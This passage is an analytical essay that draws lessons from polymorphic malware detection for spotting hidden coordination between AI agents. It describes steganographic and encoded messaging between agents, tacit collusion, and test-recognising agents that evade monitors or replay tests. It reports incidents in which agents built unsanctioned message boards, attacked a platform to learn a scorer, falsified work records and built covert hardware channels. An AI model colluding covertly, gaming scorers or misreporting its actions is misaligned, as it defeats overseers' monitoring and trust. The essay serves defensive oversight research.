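# Lessons from polymorphic malware for detecting hidden coordination between AI agents

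## Shape-changing malware and hidden coordination between AI agents

Polymorphic malware is malicious software that rewrites part of its own code each time it copies itself. Virus writers developed it to defeat antivirus programs, which at first recognised malware by its signature, a fixed string of bytes. Lists of known signatures were of little use once the bytes differed from copy to copy, so antivirus companies turned to other methods. Emulation runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer to see what it does. Normalization rewrites code into a standard form so that disguised variants look alike. Semantic signatures describe what code does rather than how it is written.

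A similar problem has since come up with AI agents. Companies run many copies of a model at once, and a person or a program, often another AI model, monitors what they write and do. Agents that work together against their overseer's wishes could avoid detection by varying their wording, writing in code, or hiding one message inside another. Their messages would then look different each time but serve the same purpose, much as a polymorphic virus changes its code but still does the same thing. Antivirus companies have worked on detecting such viruses since about 1990, and some of what they learned may apply to AI agents.

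### Byte signatures

A program on a disk is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. When an antivirus company receives a new virus, its analysts pick out a run of bytes that every copy contains, called a signature, and add it to a database. The scanner on a customer's machine searches each file for every signature in the database, and a match means the file probably contains the virus. The main requirement, according to *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (Sharma and Sahay, 2014), is that a signature must be long enough to distinguish the malware from any benign program.

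A long signature is unlikely to match a file by chance. Sixteen bytes can take 256<sup>16</sup> values, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so a random file of ordinary size has practically no chance of containing a given sixteen-byte string. Real programs are far from random, because programmers' tools produce the same stretches of machine code repeatedly, and an analyst has to avoid those stretches when choosing a signature. Signatures chosen this way rarely flag harmless files. They also take little computation to check, because a standard search method, the Aho–Corasick algorithm, looks for all the strings in a single pass over the file. Vemparala, Di Troia and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks*, give efficiency and few false alarms as the main reasons why signatures stayed the leading method for so long.

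The weaknesses come from the same design. A scanner cannot match a virus that no analyst has seen, so the first victims get no protection and the database needs constant updating. Exact matching also fails if a single byte differs. Antivirus companies loosened the match with wildcards, which accept any byte at a given position, but each wildcard makes an accidental match more likely. The method also assumes, as Sharma and Sahay state explicitly, that malware keeps much the same structure from one copy to the next, but virus writers control that structure and began to change it.

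### From encrypted to metamorphic code

A toy program shows what they changed. On an imaginary computer, each instruction has three digits, and the first names the operation. Operation 1 puts a number in a numbered box, so `113` puts the number 3 in box 1. Operation 2 adds one box to another, so `212` adds the contents of box 2 to box 1. Operation 3 prints the contents of a box, and operation 0 does nothing, whatever digits follow it. The program `113 124 212 310` puts 3 in box 1 and 4 in box 2, adds them and prints 7. An antivirus company that wanted to detect this program could use `124 212` as its signature.

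Three more operations act on whatever comes after a colon in the file. Operation 6 adds a number to every digit there, operation 7 subtracts one (`705` subtracts 5), and operation 8 runs the result. Digits wrap around, so 9 plus 1 gives 0. Every file in the table prints 7.

| Type | One copy | Another copy | What the two files share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | `113 124 212 310` | `113 124 212 310` | Everything |
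| Encrypted | `705 800 : 668 679 767 865` | `702 800 : 335 346 434 532` | The decryption routine, apart from its key |
| Oligomorphic | `705 800 : 668 679 767 865` | `608 800 : 335 346 434 532` | A routine from the same short list |
| Polymorphic | `603 705 041 800 : 335 346 434 532` | `704 026 702 601 093 800 : 668 679 767 865` | Only `800`, until the body decrypts |
| Metamorphic | `113 124 212 310` | `152 255 067 183 285 380` | No run of three digits |

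Encrypted malware stores the main part of its program, the body, in scrambled form, along with a short routine that unscrambles it. The first example was Cascade, a virus for the DOS operating system. Each copy used a new key, so its body looked different. The ciphers were simple, and Vemparala and colleagues explain that stronger encryption would have helped a virus writer little. The file has to contain everything it needs to decrypt itself, so anyone who runs it obtains the plain body. The decryption routine stayed the same from copy to copy. In the table, its signature is `70? 800`, with a wildcard for the key, and this matches both files.

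Oligomorphic malware uses one of several built-in decryption routines or assembles one from interchangeable parts. Whale, a DOS virus from 1990, had a few dozen routines, and Memorial, a later Windows 95 virus, could build 96. Analysts could still write a signature for each routine, but this took more work.

Polymorphic malware took this option away by generating a new decryption routine for every copy, with so many possible versions (millions, according to Sharma and Sahay) that nobody could list them. The first known example is 1260, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990 by adding a cipher with a randomised decryption routine to an older virus called Vienna. Whale dates from the same year, so the types are ordered more by how thoroughly they change than by date. Around 1992, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a ready-made component that other people could attach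 to their own viruses, and from then on polymorphism took much less skill.

The two polymorphic routines in the table have only `800` in common, which many innocent programs would also contain, but both bodies decrypt to the same twelve digits. Emulation defeats polymorphic code by letting the program decrypt itself inside a simulated computer, so the scanner can use the old signature again.

Metamorphic malware rewrites the whole program in each copy and keeps only the function, so there is no constant body to find. Vemparala and colleagues list four rewriting techniques, and the last file in the table uses all of them. The file contains a useless instruction (`067`). It makes the number 4 by doubling 2 (`152 255`), where the original stores a 4 directly. It also prepares the 4 before the 3, and uses boxes 5 and 8 instead of 1 and 2.

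A virus that used only one of these techniques was still fairly easy to catch. Regswap, the first metamorphic virus, appeared in 1998 and only swapped registers, which are a real processor's equivalent of the boxes. Its sequence of operations stayed the same, and Sharma and Sahay report that signatures with wildcards could detect it. Ghost, which appeared in 2000, reordered ten blocks of code, giving it 3,628,800 possible variants.

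Two viruses of the early 2000s went much further. Zmist took apart the program it infected, moved blocks of code to make room for itself, inserted itself in the gaps and rebuilt the program. Simile, from March 2002, used about 90 per cent of its own code for rewriting itself. Few virus writers got that far. Sharma and Sahay name several virus-making kits whose makers advertised metamorphic output but did not deliver it, and they mention that, in practice, it is hard to stop a program from growing when it keeps rewriting itself.

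### Hidden coordination and its disguises

An instance is one running copy of an AI model with its own prompt and memory. An agent is an instance that uses tools and takes actions, such as running code or sending e-mail. A monitor is a person, an ordinary program or another model that watches agents for forbidden behaviour. Hidden coordination occurs when agents work together toward a goal their overseer has not approved, in a way meant to avoid detection by the monitor.

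Agents that secretly coordinate may each stay within their permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that agents can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of which is harmful alone. Suppose a software company has two agents check each other's code, and the agents settle on approving everything unread. Approving code is their job, so only the understanding between them is improper. To detect it, a monitor has to find either the messages that set it up or the pattern of approvals that follows.

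Agents could disguise those messages in three ways. The mildest is paraphrase, where they state the same plan in different words, such as "let's wave each other's changes through" on Monday and "I'll trust your patches if you trust mine" on Tuesday. This defeats a monitor that searches for fixed phrases, much as metamorphic code defeats a byte signature. The meaning is still clear to any reader of English, including a monitor that is itself a language model.

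An encoded message is visibly in code. For example, one agent sends `K7 31 K7 09`, and the other looks it up in a list on which it means "approve". Reading the message requires a private convention, the term used here for a key, code or habit that the receiver (the agent that is to act on the message) has and the monitor lacks. Encoded messages resemble encrypted malware in that an observer who cannot read the content can still see that something is odd. An overseer could forbid agents to send text that a monitor cannot read.

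Steganography hides the existence of a message by placing it inside an innocent-looking one. For example, two agents might agree in advance that "this morning", used in place of "today", means "approve". One of them then writes "the build looked fine this morning". None of the four types of malware closely matches this. A polymorphic virus can look strange as long as it matches no entry in the database, whereas a steganographic message has to look ordinary. A monitor may understand every word of such a message and still miss the hidden one. Zmist comes nearest, because it scatters its code through the code of a legitimate program.

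Hidden coordination requires an attempt to escape the monitor, but agents can also collude openly, pursuing a forbidden end in plain language in a place where nobody happens to look. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts on a small German volunteer wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers to their tasks and ways around the restrictions on them. The investigators define collusion as agents cooperating to gain an advantage that their developers did not intend, which covers both open and hidden cases.

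Agents can also act alike without exchanging anything. Two instances of one model share all their training, so they will often make the same choice on similar tasks, including the same forbidden choice. Similarly, two pupils who learn from the same faulty textbook can give the same wrong answer without copying. A monitor that relies on similarity alone may therefore mistake shared training for coordination, and this risk grows when a company runs thousands of copies of one model.

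### Two events of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to write to one another during a test of their hacking skills, although the company had meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August by METR, an outside evaluation group, counts more than 70,000 messages and files on their unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

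The message board was an unsanctioned channel, but the messages on it were not disguised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not treat communication between agents as a problem in itself, since the company builds systems whose agents confer through an approved tool. In July, however, the agents had different tasks and were using a route that nobody had approved. Their posts were clipped but legible. One post about the scoring rules began "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT", where a flag is the piece of data that proves a successful break-in. METR could sort the posts by subject without breaking any code, but there were so many that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models that were often unreliable.

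The messages were legible, but this did not lead to quick discovery. By OpenAI's account, agents had built an earlier board in May, and an internal team saw activity on it late that month. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about it. Their clean-up wiped the board as a side effect, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. An alert about unusual use of credentials exposed the affair on 19 July. A tool for unmasking disguised messages would have helped little, because no one responsible had read the board and understood what it meant.

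The agents did try to hide some of their actions from the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records of their work. They looked for ways to falsify those records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The deception was about what an agent had done, and the messages between agents stayed readable throughout. The same report also describes agents acting alike. Many agents with impossible tasks had each started looking for a way to cheat through the same internal software store, where they came upon traces of one another.

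The second event was a deliberate test, a red-team exercise in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked the barriers around the company's training systems. OpenAI described it in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), agents in separate virtual machines, with no network connection and no writable shared files, passed test secrets to one another through the hardware they shared. Most of the channels they found were slow and hard to exploit.

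These agents were following instructions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* says that they got round the barriers "when asked". A Chinese account, 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), adds that in most of the relevant tests the researchers had pointed to the channel or supplied the code. In another test, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses, and they built the channel and agreed on a signalling code themselves. The exercise is therefore good evidence that agents can communicate covertly, but little evidence about whether they are inclined to. Any monitor that works by reading the text agents send would miss these signals, because they never appear in it.

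In July, agents coordinated unasked but in readable words, and in October they signalled covertly because researchers had told them to. In neither case did agents disguise their messages to one another of their own accord. Published research offers limited help in judging how likely that is. Chu, who surveyed 116 papers on the security of AI agents up to April 2026, describes collusion between agents as severely under-studied, both in theory and in experiment. Chu sorted the papers by the part of the system under attack and by how slowly the attack unfolds. Only 9 of 144 entries combined the slower attacks with coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem or governance. One person did the sorting, so the exact count is uncertain, but such entries are clearly scarce.

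### Measuring a detector

Research on malware and research on AI agents use the same few measures of success. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 conversations between agents, 50 of which contain hidden coordination, and flags some of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty conversations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent conversations | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is the share of guilty cases that a detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2 per cent. Judging a detector requires both figures, because it could achieve perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid false positives by flagging nothing.

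Most detectors score each case, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

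Suppose two guilty conversations score 0.9 and 0.6, and three innocent ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one guilty and one innocent conversation. The guilty one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose one gives its highest scores to 5 per cent of the innocent cases, the next highest to all the guilty cases, and the lowest to the remaining innocent cases. A random guilty case outscores a random innocent one 95 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1 per cent has to set the threshold among those top-scoring innocent cases, so the detector catches no guilty ones.

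## What a disguise must leave unchanged

Emulation, normalization and semantic signatures all rest on the argument that a disguise can change only part of what it hides, because the rest is needed for it to do its job. A detector that measures what the disguise must preserve will therefore work whatever the disguise. Disguised malware must preserve the program's function, and hidden coordination must preserve the receiver's ability to decode the message and act on it.

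Both premises are roughly true, but each has gaps, and the gaps are wider for agents than for malware.

### What has to survive

A virus that no longer infects or damages anything is of no use to its writer. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, by Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, starts from the fact that all variants of a virus must still do the same harm, however different they look. *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation*, by Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), examines the extreme case of a program that has to guess the random key to its own harmful part. It proves that, if the encryption is sound, no detector can reliably tell such a program from a harmless one with the same disguise. But the program is useless as malware, because it will almost certainly never guess the key on its victim's machine.

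A virus writer can get close to that extreme by preserving the malware's function on only one target. Some malware takes its decryption key from the machine it targets, for example from the user's name. It decrypts itself and runs only on that machine, and stays encrypted everywhere else, including in an antivirus laboratory. Asghar and colleagues consider this by far the most resilient technique they examined. A defender who does not know the target may never see the malware run.

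Hidden messages are similar, since they need to work for only one reader. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that senders hide messages to achieve some further goal, like the prisoners in the field's standard example, who want to plan an escape. The value of the message must therefore show in what the receiver does, though it may not show soon. If one agent tells another to keep quiet when the auditors come next month, a test that ends today will not detect the message's effect.

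Every copy of a polymorphic virus has the same function, so an analyst who has studied one copy knows what to look for in the next. Agents that coordinate secretly may send "approve" today and "reject" tomorrow, but only their private convention stays the same from message to message. An overseer usually has to infer that convention by comparing the messages with what the receiver does next.

### Measuring what survives

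Suppose an antivirus company runs harmful and harmless programs on a set of test inputs and records the outputs. If someone then disguises the programs without changing what they do, the outputs stay the same, so the company can run the disguised programs on the same inputs and recognise them from its records. Asghar and colleagues proved that a detector that works this way makes no more mistakes after the disguise than before, provided a manageable number of inputs is enough to tell the harmful programs from the harmless ones.

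That condition is hard to meet because no general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Detectors therefore measure something easier that usually goes with the function, often the sequence of system calls. These are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Péchoux and Ta, whose work inspired *FEEBO* (2015), showed that a virus writer can also change this sequence without changing the function.

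The "function" that a disguise must preserve is loosely defined. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, Collberg, Thomborson and Low wanted to protect honest software from copying, and they required only that a disguised program behave the same "as experienced by the user". It may run more slowly, create extra files or send extra messages over the internet, as long as the user does not notice. A detector that relied on those files or messages would be measuring something the disguise can change. Dalla Preda and colleagues go further and state that, for any given detector, someone can design a disguise that defeats it.

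Monitors of AI agents face the same difficulty. They cannot see directly whether a receiver can decode a message. They can see the wording, the meaning and the receiver's next action, and a hidden message may depend on only one of these.

### Matching the parts

The toy program and the two code-reviewing agents from the previous section show how the parts correspond.

| Polymorphic malware | In the toy program | Hidden coordination | Between the two agents |
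|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted body | `335 346 434 532` | Hidden message | "Approve", inside "the build looked fine this morning" |
| Decryption routine | `603 705 041 800` | Private convention | "This morning" in place of "today" means "approve" |
| Execution | The program prints 7 | The receiver's action | The second agent approves the code unread |

The counterpart of emulation would be to let the receiver read the message and to watch what it does next.

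### Where the match fails

Polymorphic malware carries its own decoder, but a coded message such as "the build looked fine this morning" does not. The decoder is in the agent that receives it, perhaps in its prompt, notes or training, so a monitor that studies only the message may never find it.

A company that runs both agents can get around this by replaying the message to the receiver. According to Anwar and colleagues, such a test requires the overseer to be able to intercept the message and replay it, observe the response without letting it do real damage, and see the effect before the test ends. If the receiver belongs to another company, the overseer may not be able to do any of this.

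Malware and hidden coordination also differ in where the harm can be seen. Dalla Preda and colleagues define malware by the damage it is designed to do to the machine that runs it or to the network it uses, and an analyst can often see that damage by running one copy. An agent that approves one change without reading it may just be careless, so someone has to compare both agents' records to see that they are coordinating.

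Even testing agents in pairs can underestimate how much they collude in larger groups. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave between 2 and 128 copies of a model the same four-question quiz. Each copy's notes held only two of the four answers, and a rule forbade sharing. All the copies could write on a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's answer only by typing the exact title of the page. Tan and colleagues counted how often a copy that lacked an answer got it right after reading another copy's page. Averaged over five models, this rate rose from 17 per cent with 2 copies to 56 per cent with 128. The behaviour of pairs predicted the rate well in groups of up to 16. In larger groups, most models colluded more than the pairs suggested, partly because copies reacted to what many others had already written.

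The copies in this experiment had not agreed on page titles beforehand, and their instructions did not mention that the others were copies of the same model. They found one another's pages because they tended to make the same choices. One model, Qwen3-8B, used the question's wording for 51 per cent of its titles. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point, or Schelling point, meaning an option that several parties pick independently because it stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same theory to study when models coordinate without communicating. When Tan and colleagues mixed Qwen3-8B with another model, Gemma 3 27B, the two favoured different titles, and the mixed group colluded less than the separate groups did on average.

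A convention that comes from shared training has no real counterpart in malware, where somebody has to write the decryption routine. It also makes hidden messages harder to find. A monitor can look for them by comparing the receiver with an outsider, a comparable agent that lacks the private convention, but if the outsider is another copy of the same model, it may know the convention too. Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Outsiders based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the content than outsiders based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models of one family may share habits that help them decode it, but they also mention that GPT-5 may have stricter safeguards.

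The last mismatch is that a virus does little except spread and do harm, so a defender who has seen what it does can usually judge it, whereas agents spend most of their time on useful work. When they approve code or set prices, that is usually part of the work. Cooperation between competitors can also be innocent. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a paper on AI agents that compete to sell goods, applies two tests for open collusion: whether a proposal concerns what the agents sell to customers, and whether it would harm outside parties. Fixing retail prices meets both tests, while pooling orders to a supplier counts as neutral.

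A disguise does not prove wrongdoing. Honest companies obfuscate their software to protect it from copying, and two agents that work together for a long time may settle on harmless abbreviations.

### Three pairs of sellers

Three pairs of AI sellers could all keep their prices at 90 when competition would push them down to 82, each pair in a different way. The open pair agrees to do this in plain messages such as "let's both stay at 90". The coding pair uses messages in which a first letter of S means "keep your price" and a first letter of L means "lower it". The bonus pair exchanges only ordinary remarks about the market, but each seller earns a bonus that depends on their combined profit. The prices are the same in all three cases, but a disguise would have to preserve something different in each.

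The open pair can reword their agreement freely, but the meaning has to stay the same or they will not understand each other. A monitor that reads for meaning should therefore catch them.

The coding pair can also change what its messages mean. "Supply looks steady" and "Sunny weather ahead" give the same instruction because both start with S. The link between the first letter and the partner's next price stays the same. An overseer can disrupt the code by rewording a message, then check whether the partner sets a different price. This test would fail if the code were in the subject, with weather meaning "keep" and shipping meaning "lower", because a faithful rewording keeps the subject.

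*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested similar cases in a simulated market, using a code and messages the researcher had written in advance. A monitor model that read only one colluding seller's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets. These included ten where the seller openly stated an intention ("Sticking with my ask this hour"), which on its own does not look like an agreement. When the monitor read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody colluded, because the sellers there talked freely about minimum prices. So even for the open pair, a message with a plain meaning may not be enough to show collusion. A replay test found the first-letter code, but neither the monitor nor the replay test could identify the markets where the sellers shared only a bonus.

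The bonus pair has no hidden message to decode. Its behaviour is close to what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls tacit collusion, in which agents settle on a common strategy just by watching one another's actions. In the report's example, margins at German petrol stations rose by about 36 per cent in local markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software, although the programs had no channel for communication. Similar models seem especially prone to this. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, and differences between the agents weakened the effect.

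High prices, however, are weak evidence of collusion. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) argue for looking instead at how a seller would respond if its rival cheated. They copied a simulated market mid-run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's reaction with its behaviour in the original. Agents trained in two different ways earned the same high profits when each was paired with a copy of itself. Only one kind responded to price cuts by cutting its own price, and this made cheating unprofitable in just four of nine training runs.

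For sellers that compete, then, an investigator would look for a threat that may never show in ordinary trading. Even this could miss the bonus pair, who gain nothing by undercutting each other and so need no threat. The best evidence against them is the bonus itself, which the investigator would have to look for in their instructions or contracts.

### Agents that recognise a test

Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, also apply lessons from malware to AI agents, but they address evasion of testing rather than hidden coordination. Some malware checks whether it is running in an analyst's simulated machine and, if it is, behaves harmlessly. They argue that an agent could do the same if it works in many steps, can examine its surroundings with its tools, and gains something by appearing safe. Leftover files or unusual delays could reveal a test to the agent,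 which would then look safer in tests than it is in use.

Several experiments support parts of this argument. Aonzo and colleagues cite studies in which models could tell test prompts from real ones, or deliberately did poorly on tests of particular abilities. In another study, researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a change in the year stated in the prompt.

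Aonzo and colleagues write, "We do not claim that agents are malware," and call the evidence preliminary because it comes from controlled conditions. Their argument also applies to agents without stable goals, because flawed rewards or the wording of a prompt can also make behaviour in a test unrepresentative. They recommend that companies test an agent in several versions of its environment and report the worst result. They also recommend giving the agent realistic tools while blocking irreversible actions, treating attempts to examine the test as a warning sign, and repeating the tests without notice after release.

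Aonzo and colleagues ask whether an agent behaves differently when someone is testing it. Detecting hidden coordination means finding out whether several agents share something that the monitor cannot read. Two agents could pass hidden messages while behaving identically in tests and in use, and an agent that behaves well only in tests may be acting alone. Aonzo and colleagues discuss coordination only briefly, noting that agents that interact repeatedly may drift away from ordinary language and that the result could serve as a covert channel. They add that this drift is usually a by-product of optimisation.

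An overseer can replay a message to see how the receiver reacts, but a receiver that recognises the replay as a test could ignore any code hidden in the message, much as a virus that recognises an emulator can stay dormant. Denamganaï assumes that the colluding agents do not know about the test.

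## Emulation: running suspicious code until it decrypts itself

Antivirus companies began to build emulators into their scanners around 1995, after several years of trying to recognise polymorphic viruses by their decryption routines.

### Listing the decryption routines

The routines change with every copy, but the part of the virus that writes them, called the mutation engine, does not. Analysts therefore took each engine apart and wrote a small program to recognise the routines it could produce. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) reports that each program took a trained analyst days or months to write, often slowed the scanner down, and was prone to false alarms because a good engine's routines took so many forms that they were hard to tell from legitimate code.

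Scanners had to catch every copy of a polymorphic virus. Ször and Ferrie recall in *Hunting For Metamorphic* (2001) that when Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine appeared, most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10 per cent. If the user restores the detected files from a backup, the virus spreads again from the missed ones. Each round leaves a few more undetected copies, until every file on the machine may be infected while the scanner detects nothing.

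Scanners could undo simple ciphers directly by guessing the type of cipher, a shortcut that antivirus researchers called x-raying. In the toy program from the first section, any mixture of operations 6 and 7 amounts to adding the same number to every digit. A scanner could try all ten possibilities and search each result for the signature `124 212`. X-raying fails when the cipher is too complicated to guess.

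*On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) later measured how varied decryption routines can be. Shellcode is a short piece of machine code that an attacker injects into a running program. Polymorphic shellcode carries a decryption routine of about 30 to 50 bytes. The researchers generated 10,000 routines with each of six engines and scored their variety on a scale where random bytes score 1. The engine ADMmutate scored 0.91, while two others scored below 0.1 because large parts of their routines never changed. Another engine, CLET, scored 0.63 but put the same nine-byte string into every routine, which could serve as a signature. The fixed parts differed between engines, so a signature for one engine would not detect the others.

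The researchers also wanted to know how much code of this kind could exist, including code that no one had written an engine to produce. Starting from about 45,000 known examples, a search program repeatedly altered and recombined ten-byte strings, ran each one in an emulator, and kept those that rewrote memory close to themselves. After several weeks it had found about two million different strings, with no sign that it was running out of new ones. Their byte values were spread so evenly that a statistical detector would have had no typical pattern to learn.

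Song and colleagues conclude that covering all thirty-byte routines could take on the order of 2<sup>240</sup> signatures. This is an upper limit, because it counts every possible thirty-byte string. The two million ten-byte strings were also simpler than real decryption routines, and were a tiny fraction of the roughly 10<sup>24</sup> possible. Even so, a signature database would become unmanageable long before it reached the upper limit. The search program did not need signatures, because it recognised self-modifying code by running it.

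### One run through an emulator

Antivirus scanners use the same idea in what Nachenberg calls generic decryption, which lets the virus decrypt itself. The scanner loads the file into a simulated processor with its own simulated memory and starts it at the first instruction a real computer would run. The program can damage only the simulation. At intervals, the scanner checks the memory the program has changed against ordinary signatures.

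One of the polymorphic files from the first section was `603 705 041 800 : 335 346 434 532`. The table shows what happens when this file runs in an emulator that checks for the signature `124 212`.

| Instruction | What it does | Memory after the colon | Signature found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (file as loaded) | | `335 346 434 532` | No |
| `603` | Adds 3 to every digit | `668 679 767 865` | No |
| `705` | Subtracts 5 from every digit | `113 124 212 310` | Yes |
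| `041` | Nothing | `113 124 212 310` | Yes |
| `800` | Runs the result | `113 124 212 310` | Yes |

The scanner would detect the other polymorphic copy the same way, without any information about either decryption routine. Because it can examine the whole body, it can also identify the exact virus. Nachenberg reports that analysts could now add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner in minutes or hours.

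Searching memory after every instruction would be slow. The scanner can instead search at selected moments, for example when the program starts to run memory it has written, which here happens at `800`. The instructions it is about to run must be decrypted by then.

Deciding when to stop emulating a file is harder. The scanner can't continue until it finds a virus, because most files are clean. Nachenberg considers emulating every program for five minutes, which would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but one scan of a computer with 10,000 programs would then take about 35 days. If the scanner stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could escape detection by starting with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares the problem of when to stop to the halting problem, in which Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another will ever finish. Each antivirus product used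 its own rule.

### Extracting code nobody has seen before

Generic decryption still needs a signature for the body, so it cannot identify a new virus. To identify one, analysts first have to extract the hidden code, and researchers built tools called unpackers to do this automatically. The name comes from "packed" software, which compresses or encrypts itself and restores itself when it runs.

PolyUnpack, from 2006, identifies the instructions visible in the file, then runs the program and stops at the first instruction that isn't one of them. In the toy example, it would stop at `113`, which appears nowhere in the file. Renovo, from 2007, runs the program in an emulator and records every memory location that the program writes. When the program executes code at one of those locations, Renovo extracts that code. It then continues monitoring, so it can handle malware encrypted in several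 layers, whereas PolyUnpack recovers only one layer. The Renovo paper reports that, on a large collection of real malware, the tool was more accurate than earlier ones and ran at a practical speed.

Unpacking a program does not show that it is malicious, because legitimate packed software also runs code it has just written. Somebody still has to examine the unpacked code.

Unpackers can also recover only part of the code. Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2015) that unpackers commonly rely on assumptions that packers in actual use may not meet. Many depend on the whole original program being in memory at some moment. But some packers decrypt one small block, run it and erase it before decrypting the next. Others translate parts of the program into a private instruction language and include an interpreter for it, so the original instructions never reappear.

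Emulation can also detect hidden code without a signature for it. *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes Nemu, a system that runs incoming network traffic in an emulator as if it were machine code. Most traffic is not a program, but shellcode that decrypts itself acts in characteristic ways when it runs. Nemu looks for those actions, so it can find polymorphic shellcode, which Song and colleagues thought impossible to list.

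### Code with no constant body

Ször and Ferrie define a traditional polymorphic virus as one whose complete decrypted body an observer could capture at some moment while it runs. There is no such moment with a complex metamorphic virus, even one that also encrypts itself, because the code under the encryption differs in each copy. The Zperm viruses, for example, rearranged themselves by inserting and removing jumps and useless instructions, so no fixed string could detect them in the file or in memory.

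Emulators could still handle some viruses labelled "metamorphic". Zmorph, from January 2000, rebuilt itself in memory one instruction at a time, using code that changed from copy to copy. But the rebuilt code contained a stretch that was the same in every copy, so an emulator could deal with it easily.

When nothing constant appears in memory, an emulator can still trace what a program does. The metamorphic file in the toy example, `152 255 067 183 285 380`, never produces `124 212`, however long it runs. But if the emulator pauses whenever the program is about to print, it finds a 7 in the box to be printed, as it does with the original. Many harmless programs also print a 7, so a real scanner has to combine several such observations.

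Ször and Ferrie describe this method for ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus. A DOS program requests a service from the operating system by putting numbers in the processor's registers to specify the request, then running a particular instruction. In one class of ACG viruses, two of those numbers were always the same at a certain request, although the code that set them varied. A scanner could identify the virus by checking enough requests like this. Evol, a Windows virus from July 2000, disguised even its constant data, but had to reassemble it just before passing it to a system function, so an emulator that stopped there could read it.

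An analyst had to find such points separately for each virus, and the scanner's emulator had to be able to stop at them. *Virus Bulletin* magazine regularly included ACG in its product tests, yet Ször and Ferrie report that most antivirus programs occasionally missed it. Their Symantec colleague Perriot writes in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* that emulation is widely regarded as the most powerful defence against polymorphic viruses, but that it takes a lot of computation and is of limited use against metamorphic ones. Perriot's alternative was to simplify the code, an approach related to normalization.

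### Running out of time and waiting for a trigger

A scanner has to stop emulating at some point, so a virus can try to outlast it. Bistro, a metamorphic virus from October 2000, sometimes began with a block of useless code that could repeat millions of times. A virus called Crypto caused a delay by finding its key through trial and error each time it ran, instead of storing it. This was similar to the key-guessing program that Asghar and colleagues analysed, but Crypto's search was practical and likely to succeed. According to Virus Bulletin's *Okay, so you are a Win32 emulator…* (2011), many variants of the malware Swizzor in 2008 and 2009 ran tens of millions of instructions in fake loops, well over the limits of scanners' emulators.

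The victim doesn't notice such delays, because a real processor can run tens of millions of simple instructions in a fraction of a second. An emulator has to do much more work for each instruction, and the scanner has thousands of other files to check.

Other malware acts only under certain conditions. Ször and Ferrie ask the reader to imagine running a detection test on a Sunday with several thousand virus samples that copy themselves only from Monday to Friday. A detector that waits for a program to copy itself would miss them all. Magistr infected files only if the computer had an active internet connection. An emulator can simulate a connection, but a virus might look up a particular website, and the emulator would then have to supply the genuine answer.

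A trigger defeats generic decryption only if the virus checks it before decrypting itself, or if the decryption key depends on it, as in malware that takes its key from the machine it targets. If the virus decrypts itself first and checks the date afterwards, its body is already in memory, and a scanner that has its signature can find it on any date. Ször and Ferrie expect that some viruses will evade every emulated environment, however good, and that analysts will have to write specific detection for them.

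### Code that recognises the emulator

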